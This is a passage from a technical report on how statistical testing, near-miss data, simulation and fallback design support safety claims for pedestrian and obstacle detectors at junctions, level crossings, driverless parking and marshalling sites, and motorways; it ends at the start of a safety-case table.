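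Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

If the true rate were higher than 3/T, fewer than one record in 20 of length T would be free of failures. The probability that the rate is below 3/T also depends on what the engineers knew about the system beforehand, so it may not be 95%. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/T. One failure during the period raises the 95% limit from 3/T to 4.7/T, and two raise it to 6.3/T.

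*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the failure-free hours needed to support the failure rate for each SIL. The table converts these hours into calendar time for one intersection and for 500 intersections that run all year and together accumulate 4.38 million hours annually.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours (95%) | One intersection | 500 intersections |
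|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 25 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 8 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 7 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 68 years |

An eight-month test is feasible, but it proves less than it seems to. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the 500 intersections together would still have about 4.4 dangerous failures a year. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it only even odds of running another t hours without failing. On that basis, after eight months without a dangerous failure, the chance of a further year without one anywhere in the city would be about 40%.

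Hours are also a poor unit when the hazard exists only if someone is present. An empty crossing provides no evidence about missed pedestrians, so encounters are a better unit. In the depot example, the infrastructure is allowed to miss at most one person in 20,000 encounters. Showing that it meets this limit takes 60,000 encounters without a miss, or 3.4 years at two encounters an hour. Showing instead that collisions stay within the limit of one in 10 million hours would take about 3,400 years.

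Testing one safeguard directly therefore shortens the test by a factor of 1,000, but only under the depot example's assumptions about the other safeguards. If the van's sensors always failed together with the infrastructure, the test would take about 340 years.

### Pooling sites and months

The combined operating hours of 500 intersections put an upper limit on their average failure rate even if the sites differ, but they limit the rate at each site only if the sites are all alike. A failure-free year across the city is compatible with an underlying rate of up to three failures a year, all of which could come from one badly placed camera. That camera's own record covers just 8,760 hours, which on its own can only limit its failure rate to one every four months. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the reliability of the same software can vary greatly between sites, and that nobody knows how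 to measure the "stress" of one environment to predict reliability in another.

Pooling records from many sites also adds no evidence about causes that affect every site at once. If a central server sends the wrong time to all 500 intersections, they all fail together. For such causes, a year of joint operation is only one year of evidence, and the upper limit on their rate stays at three events a year however many intersections the city adds.

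The same problem arises over time. A detector that fails in freezing fog can have a perfect record from April to October. Ladkin therefore requires future inputs to have the same statistical distribution as those in the record, and gives examples of how strictly engineers must apply this. In one, a program with a good history fails for a new customer because a combination of inputs at the new site switches it into maintenance mode. In another, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer. Without jamming, no number of operating hours would have revealed that dependence.

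Software updates shorten the usable record. If the city installs four a year, no version runs for more than about 1.1 million hours, and the city can show at best that the failure rate is below 2.7 per million hours. Counting evidence from an older version requires a separate argument about what changed.

### Failures that nobody notices

The 3/T limit also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the operator notices only a fraction q, noticed failures occur at a rate of qλ, and a record without any shows only that qλ is below 3/T. The limit on the true rate is therefore

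λ ≤ 3/(qT).

If the city notices only one in ten dangerous misses, the eight months become almost seven years. For missed pedestrians, q could be close to zero unless someone compares the log with independent video. Ladkin adds that one failure can mask another, and that the record must include the masked failures. At a junction, for example, a dead warning sign could hide the camera's failure to detect a pedestrian.

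Estimating q is difficult when failures are rare, because a sample of video may contain none. An operator could instead delete some correct detections from a recorded log and see how many of the gaps the usual review finds. It would have to do this for each kind of failure. If staff notice every dead camera but never notice when the system misses a wheelchair user, the record can bound only the rate of dead cameras.

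### The arguments of 1993 and 2016

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that some software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years.

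Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Each improvement took proportionally longer because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which takes further testing to rule out.

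Butler and Finelli then examine redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each result, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that gives roughly a one-in-100-million chance of system failure per hour. Without independence, that hourly chance could be as high as 1%.

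Testing cannot show which figure is right. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in several billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure. Knight and Leveson tested independence at failure rates high enough to measure. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Similarly, a record with no joint failures cannot prove that a camera and a lidar at the same junction never miss the same person.

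Littlewood and Strigini also ask whether a good development process could fill the gap. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system does not succeed.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still stand by the argument but reject the idea that it sets one numerical limit for all systems. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the weakest point is now often the mechanism for checking whether each result was right. A pedestrian detector's results are checked against ground truth, so even if a computer can replay a million hours of video, somebody still has to establish where the people were.

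The best-known version of the argument for road vehicles is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. This is the 3/T formula again, with miles in place of hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

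These figures apply to deaths. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the failure-free distance is only about 4 million miles. The method can therefore produce useful results for frequent, less serious events, which is one reason for the interest in near misses.

### Adding engineering evidence

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as agreeing with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion when accident-free driving is the only evidence. Developers usually have other evidence, such as design reviews, simulation results, and proofs about the simpler parts of the system. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with an operating record, but it needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before operation begins. Few engineers could justify a complete distribution, and the choice of prior strongly affects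 the result when the record contains no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. It then uses whichever distribution fits that statement and gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove what this distribution is. For a failure-free record, the confidence θ that the system meets its goal sits exactly at the goal ε, and the remaining 1 − θ sits just above the limit p that the operator wants to claim. After T failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

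θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for T gives

T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Suppose the city wants to claim fewer than one failure per million hours, and its engineers are 90% confident that they have met a design goal of one per hundred million. The conservative method requires about 755,000 failure-free hours, or two months at the 500 intersections, compared with eight months under the 3/T formula. With only 10% confidence, it requires 5.2 million hours, or 14 months. The conservative method therefore requires more evidence than the 3/T formula when the engineers' confidence is weak, and roughly the same amount when it is 50%. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which become 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter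 than the design goal, because the engineers' prior confidence gives no reason to believe a stricter claim.

A single failure can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the city's engineers also state that no such system can fail less than once in a trillion hours. Under the least favourable distribution, a system that met its goal would fail only that rarely, so one failure is strong evidence that this system does not meet it. The city would need about 14.6 million hours with no further failure, which would take 3.3 years of operation, compared with 13 months under the ordinary formula. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the required distance to 3.88 billion miles, 16 times the classical figure.

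The argument depends on whether the 90% confidence is justified. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a supplier relying on its track record alone would need eight earlier systems, all known to have met the goal of one failure in a hundred million hours. The city would need 68 years of operation to establish this for even one of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. This could work for a geometric lidar check that stops a vehicle when something is in its path, but 90% confidence in a learned pedestrian detector is much harder to justify.

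Zhao and colleagues also calculate how far a safety record from one city supports a claim about another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, enough to support the claim there. If the assessors are certain that city B is no more dangerous, they need no further driving. If they are 99% confident, they need about 19 million more miles in B, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. An operator who wants to use evidence from existing intersections at a new one therefore needs very good reasons to think that the new site is no harder.

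Doubt about independence can make a longer failure-free record weaker evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for clustered failures by giving an execution that follows a failure its own chance of failing. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a similar model for a safety monitor in a car. With any doubt about independence, the confidence they can guarantee first rises as failure-free results accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long failure-free run may mean that the detector is good or that conditions have been easy throughout, and the conservative calculation eventually gives more weight to the second explanation. Knowing that the record includes hard conditions would help to rule out that explanation.

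Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with logs that record an error but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. The missing detail makes no difference while the record contains no failures. After one failure, however, taking the type of error into account can increase the further evidence needed to restore 95% confidence about a thousandfold in their example. If the assessors cannot rule out that a good detector practically never makes that type of error, no amount of further evidence will restore that confidence. An analysis that ignores the type can therefore be too optimistic even when it seems cautious. They propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of misses and false alarms and using the worst result.

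### Crash counts and traffic flow

A crash-free year is particularly weak evidence about a detector, because most drivers brake and most pedestrians step back, so a miss rarely leads to a crash. If one dangerous miss in 10,000 ends in a crash, q for crashes is 0.0001. A crash-free year at all 500 intersections would then show only that dangerous misses average at most about one every six days per intersection.

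Crashes also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock estimate that 382 crashes occur per 100 million miles in the United States, of which 190 appear in police reports or other records. A recorded crash may have nothing to do with the detector, and a junction that had few crashes before the system was installed will probably have few afterwards even if the system never works.

Traffic throughput can rise when pedestrian detection gets worse. If a signal adds three seconds of crossing time for a slow pedestrian, cars gain those three seconds whenever the detector misses one. An increase in vehicles per hour could therefore result from better signal timing, fewer pedestrians, or a camera that has stopped recognising some of them.

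### What near misses add

Near misses happen often enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%. The crossing near Citi Field has 5,120 near misses a year, so it reaches 96 in about a week, whereas recording 96 crashes at a junction with one crash a year would take 96 years. A single week may be unrepresentative, especially beside a stadium, but a few months of data could show whether a change to the crossing has had an effect.

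*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes the usual measures of how close road users come to colliding. Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing, and 1.5 seconds is a common threshold for a near miss. This calculation suits one car following another. For crossing paths, analysts can predict the area each road user will occupy and find when the two areas first overlap. The review cites a comparison in which the simple and more detailed calculations differed by roughly 20%, even for times below 1.5 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another entering it. It works well for pedestrians and turning vehicles, but it can't trigger a warning because it is known only after the second road user has reached the spot.

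Analysts use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from near misses. They fit a curve to the smallest recorded times to collision and extend it to zero, where a crash would occur. This assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses, which is doubtful when a detector fails, because a driver who relies on a warning that never comes may not brake.

Measurement errors matter most near the threshold. If a car is 15 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. With errors of one metre in the gap and one metre a second in the speed, the measured time could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.8 seconds. Random errors may also increase the total count of near misses. Encounters just above the threshold are usually more common than those just below it, so more are wrongly counted as near misses than wrongly left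 out, and a dirtier sensor could make a junction look more dangerous.

Tracking failures can have the opposite effect. According to the review, lost tracks and swapped identities tend to cluster where road users are negotiating who goes first, which is also where near misses occur. A tracker can therefore score well on a standard benchmark and still lose many of these encounters.

### When the detector counts its own near misses

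The problem is worse when the same sensors operate the safety system and measure its results, as at Citi Field. Suppose a crossing has 1,000 pedestrian near misses a year, and the detector recognises the pedestrian in 800 of them. The city then adds a warning that prevents 60% of the near misses in which the detector recognises the pedestrian.

| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian recognised | 800 | 320 | 60% |
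| Pedestrian missed | 200 | 200 | None |
| True total | 1,000 | 520 | 48% |
| Total in the system's records | 800 | 320 | 60% |

The warning does help, but the records overstate how much. They also omit all 200 near misses in which the system failed, which now make up 38% of the total. If the lens then gets dirty and the detector recognises fewer pedestrians, the number of recorded near misses falls again while the crossing becomes more dangerous.

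Independent measurement avoids this. The review cites a study that used a group of drones to measure time to collision and post-encroachment time at two busy junctions in Manchester. Drones cannot stay up for long, but a few flights before and after a change could check the roadside figures. Reviewers could then check each near miss in the drone footage against the detector's log to see whether the detector recognised the pedestrian and whether the warning came in time. They would learn more about the detector from this than from a change in the total number of near misses.

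Successful interventions are also hard to evaluate, as Salako and Muhammad describe for vehicle monitors. If a car brakes and there is no collision, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary. The analyst has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the estimate depends on a model of how everyone would have moved. The same problem arises when a crossing extends its walk signal.

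### Collisions avoided in simulation

Simulation can run the same encounter with and without the roadside system, and include collisions too dangerous to stage. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) recreated emergency-braking tests from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, at a simulated junction with 12 roadside sensor units. A collision counted as avoided if the detector found the pedestrian or cyclist in three consecutive frames, early enough for the car to stop.

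| Scenario | Frames in which the car detected the person | Collisions avoided by the car alone | Frames in which at least one roadside unit detected the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars | 14.0% | 65.6% | 98.9% |
| Cyclist emerges from behind a wall | 5.1% | About 33% | 99.4% |
| Cyclist rides ahead of the car | 89.2% | 100% | 99.5% |

The share of frames with a detection was a poor predictor of the share of collisions avoided. The car detected the pedestrian in only 14% of frames but avoided two-thirds of the collisions, because it often detected the pedestrian in time to brake. In one run with the hidden cyclist at 60 km/h, the detections came about 1.5 seconds too late.

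Individual roadside units also performed very differently from one another, so a city that installed only one could not expect the near-perfect results of all twelve together. With the hidden pedestrian, two units each avoided every collision, while four others faced the wrong way and avoided none. With the cyclist riding ahead, results for individual units ranged from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on viewing direction.

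Gamerdinger and colleagues allowed only 25 milliseconds for processing and communication. The small car that Yu and colleagues tested at a campus junction took about 180 milliseconds from perception to response. At 60 km/h, the difference adds 2.6 metres to the stopping distance. The number of runs also limits what a perfect score can prove. The car's 65.6% success rate is consistent with 21 successes in 32 runs. If a roadside unit avoided all 32 collisions, and the runs were a random sample of real encounters, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9%.

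## What the system does when perception fails

Operating records can seldom show that a detector misses people rarely enough, so designers often rely on the rest of the system for safety. They usually choose a safe state, such as a stopped vehicle or a red signal, for the system to enter when something fails. This works for detected failures, such as a dead sensor or a lost radio link. But an undetected failure, such as a missed pedestrian, doesn't trigger the safe state, so only a safeguard that works without the detector can prevent harm.

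How much a design can guarantee therefore depends on what happens by default.

| Setting | Detector sends nothing | Detector misses someone or something |
|---|---|---|
| Level crossing | Signal stays at red | Signal may clear for the train |
| Traffic signal with walk extension | Ordinary timing, or an extension in every cycle | Ordinary timing |
| Driverless parking or marshalling | Vehicle stops | Vehicle may keep moving |
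| Motorway | Traffic continues until staff act | Traffic continues |

### Level crossings

At a crossing with obstacle detection, a train may proceed only on positive evidence that the way is clear. In the sequence Rail Engineer describes, the signal clears only after one system has confirmed that the barriers are down and a separate one has confirmed that nothing is left between them. A radar that loses power sends no confirmation, so the signal stays at red and the failure delays trains.

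The alternative is a person, who can also make mistakes. *Introducing Automated Obstacle Detection to British Level Crossings* (Dent and Marinov, 2017) describes a collision in April 2016, when a signaller lost awareness of a train and told a tractor driver it was safe to cross. The train was about a minute away, and the collision seriously injured the driver. Britain is also moving its signallers into large regional centres, where they cannot watch every crossing.

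The first British crossings with obstacle detection use radar, plus lidar to improve the detection of low objects. L.B. Foster's *Network Rail*, a supplier's account of the lidar, explains that the railway wanted it to detect a nine-year-old child lying on the crossing, which the engineers turned into a requirement to detect any object 115 millimetres in size. After three months of ground tests, the system had a 12-month trial at Filey in Yorkshire. Connecting it to the signalling was difficult because the relay circuits had to respond correctly to the detector's failures as well as to obstacles.

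### Asking only whether anything is there

Under the 115-millimetre requirement, as with the lidar check suggested for depots, the detector only has to establish whether an object is there. An engineer can test this directly by placing a 115-millimetre block at half-metre intervals across the crossing. A crossing 10 metres by 8 has 357 such positions, and the engineer can repeat the test in rain or after a repair.

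Rail Engineer's *Another candidate for safer level crossings?* describes a laser detector from the Japanese company IHI that also works this way. It scans the crossing in three dimensions, keeps the points above the road surface, groups neighbouring points into objects, and calculates each object's size and position. IHI installed the first one in 2005, and about 3,000 are now in use.

Occlusion also matters much less here than at a road junction. A car that hides a person from the laser is itself an obstacle, so it keeps the signal at red. One laser can therefore cover a whole crossing if nothing permanent blocks its view.

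All this depends on the barriers, which normally keep the crossing empty while a train approaches. A busy junction is never empty, so a system that used the same check would never let anyone move.

This simpler task is easier to assure against misses but causes more false alarms. Operators do not want to stop trains for newspapers, cardboard boxes or umbrellas that nobody is holding. Radar avoids some of these stops because an empty cardboard box reflects little of its signal, but the slush that caused problems for British detectors was harder to distinguish from a real obstacle. Any rule for ignoring harmless objects could also make the detector miss a real obstacle, so each rule needs its own safety argument.

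Suppliers have built crossing radars to SIL 4, and IHI's detector has SIL 3 certification, or SIL 4 for the Italian market. These ratings are good evidence about the electronics and the development process, but whether 115 millimetres is the right size is a question for the hazard analysis. IHI's detector processes its data on two sets of hardware and compares the results, which can reveal a faulty processor. However, both sets use data from the same laser head, so both miss an object that returns no echo.

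### The cost of holding a train

The early Italian beam system was safe but often unavailable in bad weather. It also needed regular calibration and many sensors per crossing, whereas a newer Italian radar normally needs one sensor. Rail Engineer reports that the installed radars had produced no false alarms, but the supplier helped with the article, and deliveries were still under way when it was written.

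Using two sensors involves the same trade-off between safety and availability. Suppose a radar and a lidar each report a false obstacle in one closure in 200, independently of each other. If either can hold the signal at red, about one closure in 100 ends in a false stop, which at 100 closures a day delays about one train a day. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce false stops to one every 400 days, but the train would no longer stop for an obstacle that only one sensor detected, such as a low object that the lidar was added to find.

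The check also makes road users wait longer. Dent and Marinov cite an average closure time of 227 seconds for manually controlled barriers. Automatic half-barrier crossings, which do not check for obstacles before the train arrives, close much later. Half of trains reach them within 50 seconds of the start of the closing sequence, and 95% within 75 seconds. These figures do not measure quite the same interval, but they suggest that full protection can add two minutes or more to the wait.

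This is partly because the crossing has to be closed and clear while the train can still stop at the signal. Long waits are also hazardous, because some people try to cross anyway. Designers keep the warning time at half-barrier crossings short to discourage drivers from weaving around the barriers. Dent and Marinov saw pedestrians at Lincoln run across as the barriers were about to close, despite a new footbridge beside the crossing.

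A stopped train is fairly safe, since the signals behind it hold back other trains. The greater danger comes when staff have to restart it without the detector. Somebody must check the crossing by eye, or the train must approach slowly enough for its driver to stop. If false alarms are frequent, staff may expect them and check less carefully, which brings back the human error that the detector was meant to remove.

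An undetected failure has no such fallback. If both sensors miss a child, the signal clears as usual with the barriers down. The check also cannot protect someone who climbs over a barrier once the train is too close to stop. This matters because most of the harm at camera-monitored full-barrier crossings involves people rather than vehicles. Dent and Marinov report that 91% of that harm came from trains hitting members of the public, or from the crossing equipment trapping or striking people or vehicles.

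### Traffic signals

Traffic signals have a safeguard that works regardless of detector output, but it only protects against conflicting signals being on together. In North America, the signal cabinet contains a conflict monitor, which is separate from the controller and measures the voltages going to the lamps. Engineers program it with the pairs of signals that may be on together. With 16 signal groups there are 120 pairs, so this part of the specification is 120 yes-or-no answers, which a technician can check one by one. If two conflicting greens stay on together for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the signals flash until a technician resets it.

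Camera errors cannot affect this check, because the monitor does not use the cameras. For the same reason, the monitor cannot protect a slow pedestrian when the system fails to extend the crossing time. The walk signal has ended by the time the cross traffic gets a green, so the two displays do not conflict. The monitor also would not prevent a dangerous turn on Bellevue's flashing yellow arrow. Drivers may face oncoming traffic whenever that arrow is flashing, so the monitor has to allow it even if the detector has missed an approaching car.

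The controller handles detected sensor failures separately. It can flag a vehicle detector as possibly faulty if it has been on for many minutes without a break, or off throughout a busy day. It then places a default call, which gives that approach a green in every cycle as if somebody were always waiting. This wastes green time when the road is empty, but without it, a detector stuck off could leave a cyclist waiting at a red light indefinitely, and the cyclist might eventually ride through the red.

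The designer has to decide whether the signal should extend the walk time in every cycle or not at all when the camera fails. Without extensions, slow pedestrians get only the ordinary timing. Extending every cycle protects them but makes everyone else wait longer. At the hypothetical crossing with 20,000 signal cycles a month, adding two three-second extensions to every cycle would take about 33 hours of signal time a month, or nearly 5% of the total.

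The city can use the same figure to weigh undetected misses against the signal time the detector saves. Without the detector, the city could give everyone the longer crossing time. With it, the city extends only 950 cycles, which takes about 1.6 hours. The detector therefore saves nearly 32 hours of signal time a month, but 100 slow pedestrians do not get the time they need. Whether that is acceptable depends on the crossing, but the city can decide without knowing why the detector missed them.

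The flashing state has hazards too. Drivers have to work out who goes first, pedestrians lose their walk signal, and both problems last until a technician arrives. Flashing is safer than conflicting greens, but a monitor that trips without cause makes the junction more dangerous.

### Driverless parking and marshalling

A slow, empty car can usually stop safely, and the industry has built its safety concept on this. *Automated Vehicle Marshalling* (Schiegg, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) presents marshalling as the first functionally safe service that relies on communication between vehicles and their surroundings. The paper's contributors come from companies including Audi, BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Bosch, Toyota and Volkswagen (IEEE Vehicular Technology Society, *Feature Articles September 2025*, 2025).

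The design separates the driving function from the safety function, as VDA and 5GAA's *Automated Valet Parking Technology Assessment and Use Case Implementation Description* (2025) both describe. The driving function plans the route and controls speed and steering. The safety function can only let the car continue, make it brake as hard as possible, or end the journey, so it cannot steer around an obstacle. It works through the driving permission, which limits the car's direction, speed and steering for a short time. In VDA's version, the car compares its own movement with these limits at least every 20 milliseconds.

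A permission is safer than a stop command because a car that must keep receiving permission to move will stop if the radio link fails, whereas a stop command sent over the failed link would have no effect. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Automated Vehicle Marshalling (AVM); Release 2* (2024), a European message standard, makes the permission optional and also provides an emergency-stop request. A system that used only the stop request would need some other time-out to protect against a lost link.

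The permission depends on a correct expiry time, and VDA's formula for it seems to contain an error. VDA counts the reaction time from the moment the sensors measure the scene. Version 1.0, from 2023, nevertheless calculates

expiry time = current time + age of the measurement + reaction time.

The printed formula should subtract the measurement's age from the reaction time instead of adding it. With a measurement 0.3 seconds old and a reaction time of one second, it gives a permission lasting 1.3 seconds instead of 0.7. The car would reject this, because VDA separately prohibits permissions that end more than a second ahead. But the car maker and the infrastructure provider may agree on a shorter reaction time. With half a second, the formula gives 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2, and the car would accept it. At 10 km/h, the car could then travel an extra 1.7 metres before braking, and checksum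 tests would not detect the error. This is probably a misprint, and 5GAA refers to a version 3.0 that was not yet public in February 2025.

### A valid command from a wrong picture

If the infrastructure misses a worker in dark overalls, it treats the path as empty and permits the car to drive straight ahead at 10 km/h. ETSI's message counter, identifier and checksum don't detect the error, because the car receives exactly what the infrastructure sent. The car therefore continues towards the worker. VDA's design does not require the car to have its own obstacle sensors, so there may be no other way to detect the worker.

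Schiegg and colleagues describe the functional safety of marshalling as guaranteed. That word is reasonable for a lost connection, because the car needs only a clock, a comparison and working brakes to react. It cannot apply to the detection of every person, because there is no accepted way to show that a learned detector reaches SIL 2, the level given in VDA's guideline.

A sensor fault can also stay undetected for a while. VDA gives the infrastructure three seconds to detect its own failures and bring the system to a safe state. If the fault makes an occupied path look empty, the infrastructure can keep issuing valid permissions during that time, while a car at 10 km/h travels about 8 metres. The one-second limit on each permission does not help, because a new permission arrives every tenth of a second.

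The standards also accept that some collisions are unavoidable. VDA's examples include a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden position too late for a human driver to stop, and one who deliberately jumps in front of the car to test it. Comparing the system with an attentive driver is a sensible way to set requirements, but someone told that the system is guaranteed to be safe may expect more than that.

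### Current deployments

Germany has approved a driverless parking system for commercial use in the P6 garage at Stuttgart airport. According to Bosch, which supplies the infrastructure, this was the world's first commercial approval of a parking system with this level of automation. The approval covers certain versions of the Mercedes S-Class and EQS. Bosch and the garage operator APCOA planned to equip 15 more German garages from 2023, starting with up to four spaces in each.

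Stereo cameras in the garage monitor the driving aisle. If they detect an unexpected obstacle, the car stops, and it continues once the route is clear. The system therefore relies on the cameras both to stop the car and to keep it stopped while the obstacle remains. If a person crouches in front of the stopped car and the cameras no longer detect them, the car may set off again. After an emergency stop, by contrast, VDA requires a human to intervene before automated driving resumes.

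Factory marshalling has a much larger operating record. *Automated Vehicle Marshalling (AVM)*, a project page from the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility (SAAM), reports that the system Embotech supplies to four BMW plants has moved more than 375,000 vehicles and run for 22,000 driverless hours, with availability above 99% at every site. BMW has since counted a million movements. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Embotech has also tested its system on a Volkswagen ID.3.

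The design again has a separate safety component that supervises the driving software, and SAAM reports that Embotech holds the first certification for this level of automation under the new European Machinery Regulation. The certification is more relevant to safety than the availability figure, because even 22,000 hours without a dangerous failure would only be evidence of a rate below about one in 7,300 hours, while SIL 2 requires a rate below one in a million hours. Vehicles in these plants can reach 30 km/h, three times VDA's limit for parking, so the sensors have to detect people much further ahead.

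### When stopping is too frequent or badly placed

A car that stops whenever its permission runs out will sometimes stop unnecessarily. VDA allows one second from the measurement to the start of braking. The infrastructure may use 650 milliseconds of that, the radio link 30 and the car 200, which leaves 120. A new permission comes every 100 milliseconds, so if every step took its full allowance, a single lost message would stop the car. If the infrastructure needed only 300 milliseconds, the car could lose three messages in a row and keep driving.

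Even a very small failure rate can cause regular emergency stops in a busy plant. SAAM's totals imply about three and a half minutes per movement, or some 2,100 messages at ten a second. BMW's 3,500 movements a day would then involve about 7.4 million messages. If one message in a million led to an expired permission, there would be about seven unnecessary emergency stops a day. An operator could reduce these stops by making permissions last longer, but the car would then drive further after a real failure.

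Each stop can hold up the vehicles behind, and staff may have to restart the car, drive it away or tow it. VDA requires the emergency stop to take account of vehicles approaching from behind, since sudden braking can cause a collision. It also warns about cars that block emergency routes or fire extinguishers. In a fire or earthquake, an operator may prefer to move cars to a better place before stopping them, but can do so only while the communication link and the sensors still work.

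Pandey and colleagues give depot workers physical buttons that stop every van within 10 metres. A worker who sees a van heading towards someone the system has missed can press one, so the buttons cover some failures that the system does not detect. However, the radius seems small. A van approaching at 15 mph from 12 metres away would reach the button in less than two seconds, but pressing the button at that distance would not stop it.

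Restarting can be as dangerous as stopping. Pandey and colleagues also require the infrastructure to store the last ten seconds of the depot's state so that it can resume after a power failure. The infrastructure could use this stored state to help identify the vans and their destinations, but should not use it to judge whether the floor is clear, because people will have moved during the outage. The sensors need to scan the whole area again before any van is allowed to move.

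Some systems can slow down instead of stopping. *Infrastructure-Assisted Collaborative Perception in Automated Valet Parking* (2024) points out that a car whose own sensors cannot see around a garage's corners must drive very slowly to be safe at these blind spots, which reduces the garage's efficiency. It proposes fixed sensors there to allow a higher speed. If a fixed sensor failed, the car could return to the low speed and rely on its own sensors. The garage would keep running, but the car would have to know that the fixed sensor had failed.

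### Motorways

A control room cannot instantly put a motorway into a safe state. Stopping all traffic whenever a radar failed would create a queue, and drivers arriving at 70 mph could run into the back of it. Traffic therefore keeps moving while staff lower the speed limit, send patrols and close a lane if they find a stopped vehicle in it.

These measures reduce the risk but do not fully replace the radar. If patrols pass every 20 minutes, a vehicle that stops at a random time waits ten minutes on average for one. In a lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour, 100 would approach the stopped vehicle in that time, compared with about three during the radar's average detection time of 16 seconds. Other drivers may report it sooner, but the control room cannot count on that.

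A lower limit gives drivers more time to react, and reducing it from 70 to 50 mph roughly halves the braking distance. Over 10 kilometres it also adds about two minutes to each journey. With 4,000 vehicles an hour, that is more than 140 hours of delay for every hour the restriction lasts. If every radar fault causes this delay, the operator has a reason to repair faults quickly, but also a reason to leave the normal limit in place when only one radar has failed.

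The fallback can interfere with equipment that still works. If staff responded to a failed radar on an English motorway by setting a 40 mph limit, traffic would be slow enough for MIDAS to suppress alerts from working radars on the same stretch. The fallback can also fail along with the detector. The power cut on the M25 in June 2025 disabled signs and signals as well as the radar, so the control room could not have used the signals to close a lane.

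Staff can start these measures only when they know the radar has failed. If a working radar misses a vehicle, or vegetation hides part of the road, the speed limit stays at 70 mph and no extra patrol sets out. Protection then has to come from measures that are always in place. An emergency area protects a driver who can reach it, whether or not the radar detects the car, and causes no delay when the radar fails. A driver who stops before reaching one still depends on approaching drivers to avoid the car until somebody notices it and closes the lane.

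## The safety case, software updates and legal duties

Test results, operating records and fallback designs each cover only some of the ways a detector can fail. A safety case combines them in one argument. It begins with the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, breaks that claim into narrower ones, and gives evidence for each. It also lists the assumptions behind the evidence so the operator can keep checking them.

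### A safety case for longer crossing times

At the invented city crossing described earlier, 1,000 people a month need more time and the detector finds 900 of them. The top claim of its safety case might be that the detector makes no group of road users less safe than fixed timing did, and that at least 85% of slow pedestrians get the extra time they need.

The claim covers one crossing, with the camera in its surveyed position, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or rain. It includes pedestrians with sticks, wheelchairs and prams. When a weather station reports snow or fog, the controller uses the ordinary timing, regardless of the detector's output. As in Aly and ElAarag's design, the controller adds three seconds at a time, at most twice.

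Seven narrower claims support the top one.

| Claim | Design analysis and testing | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|
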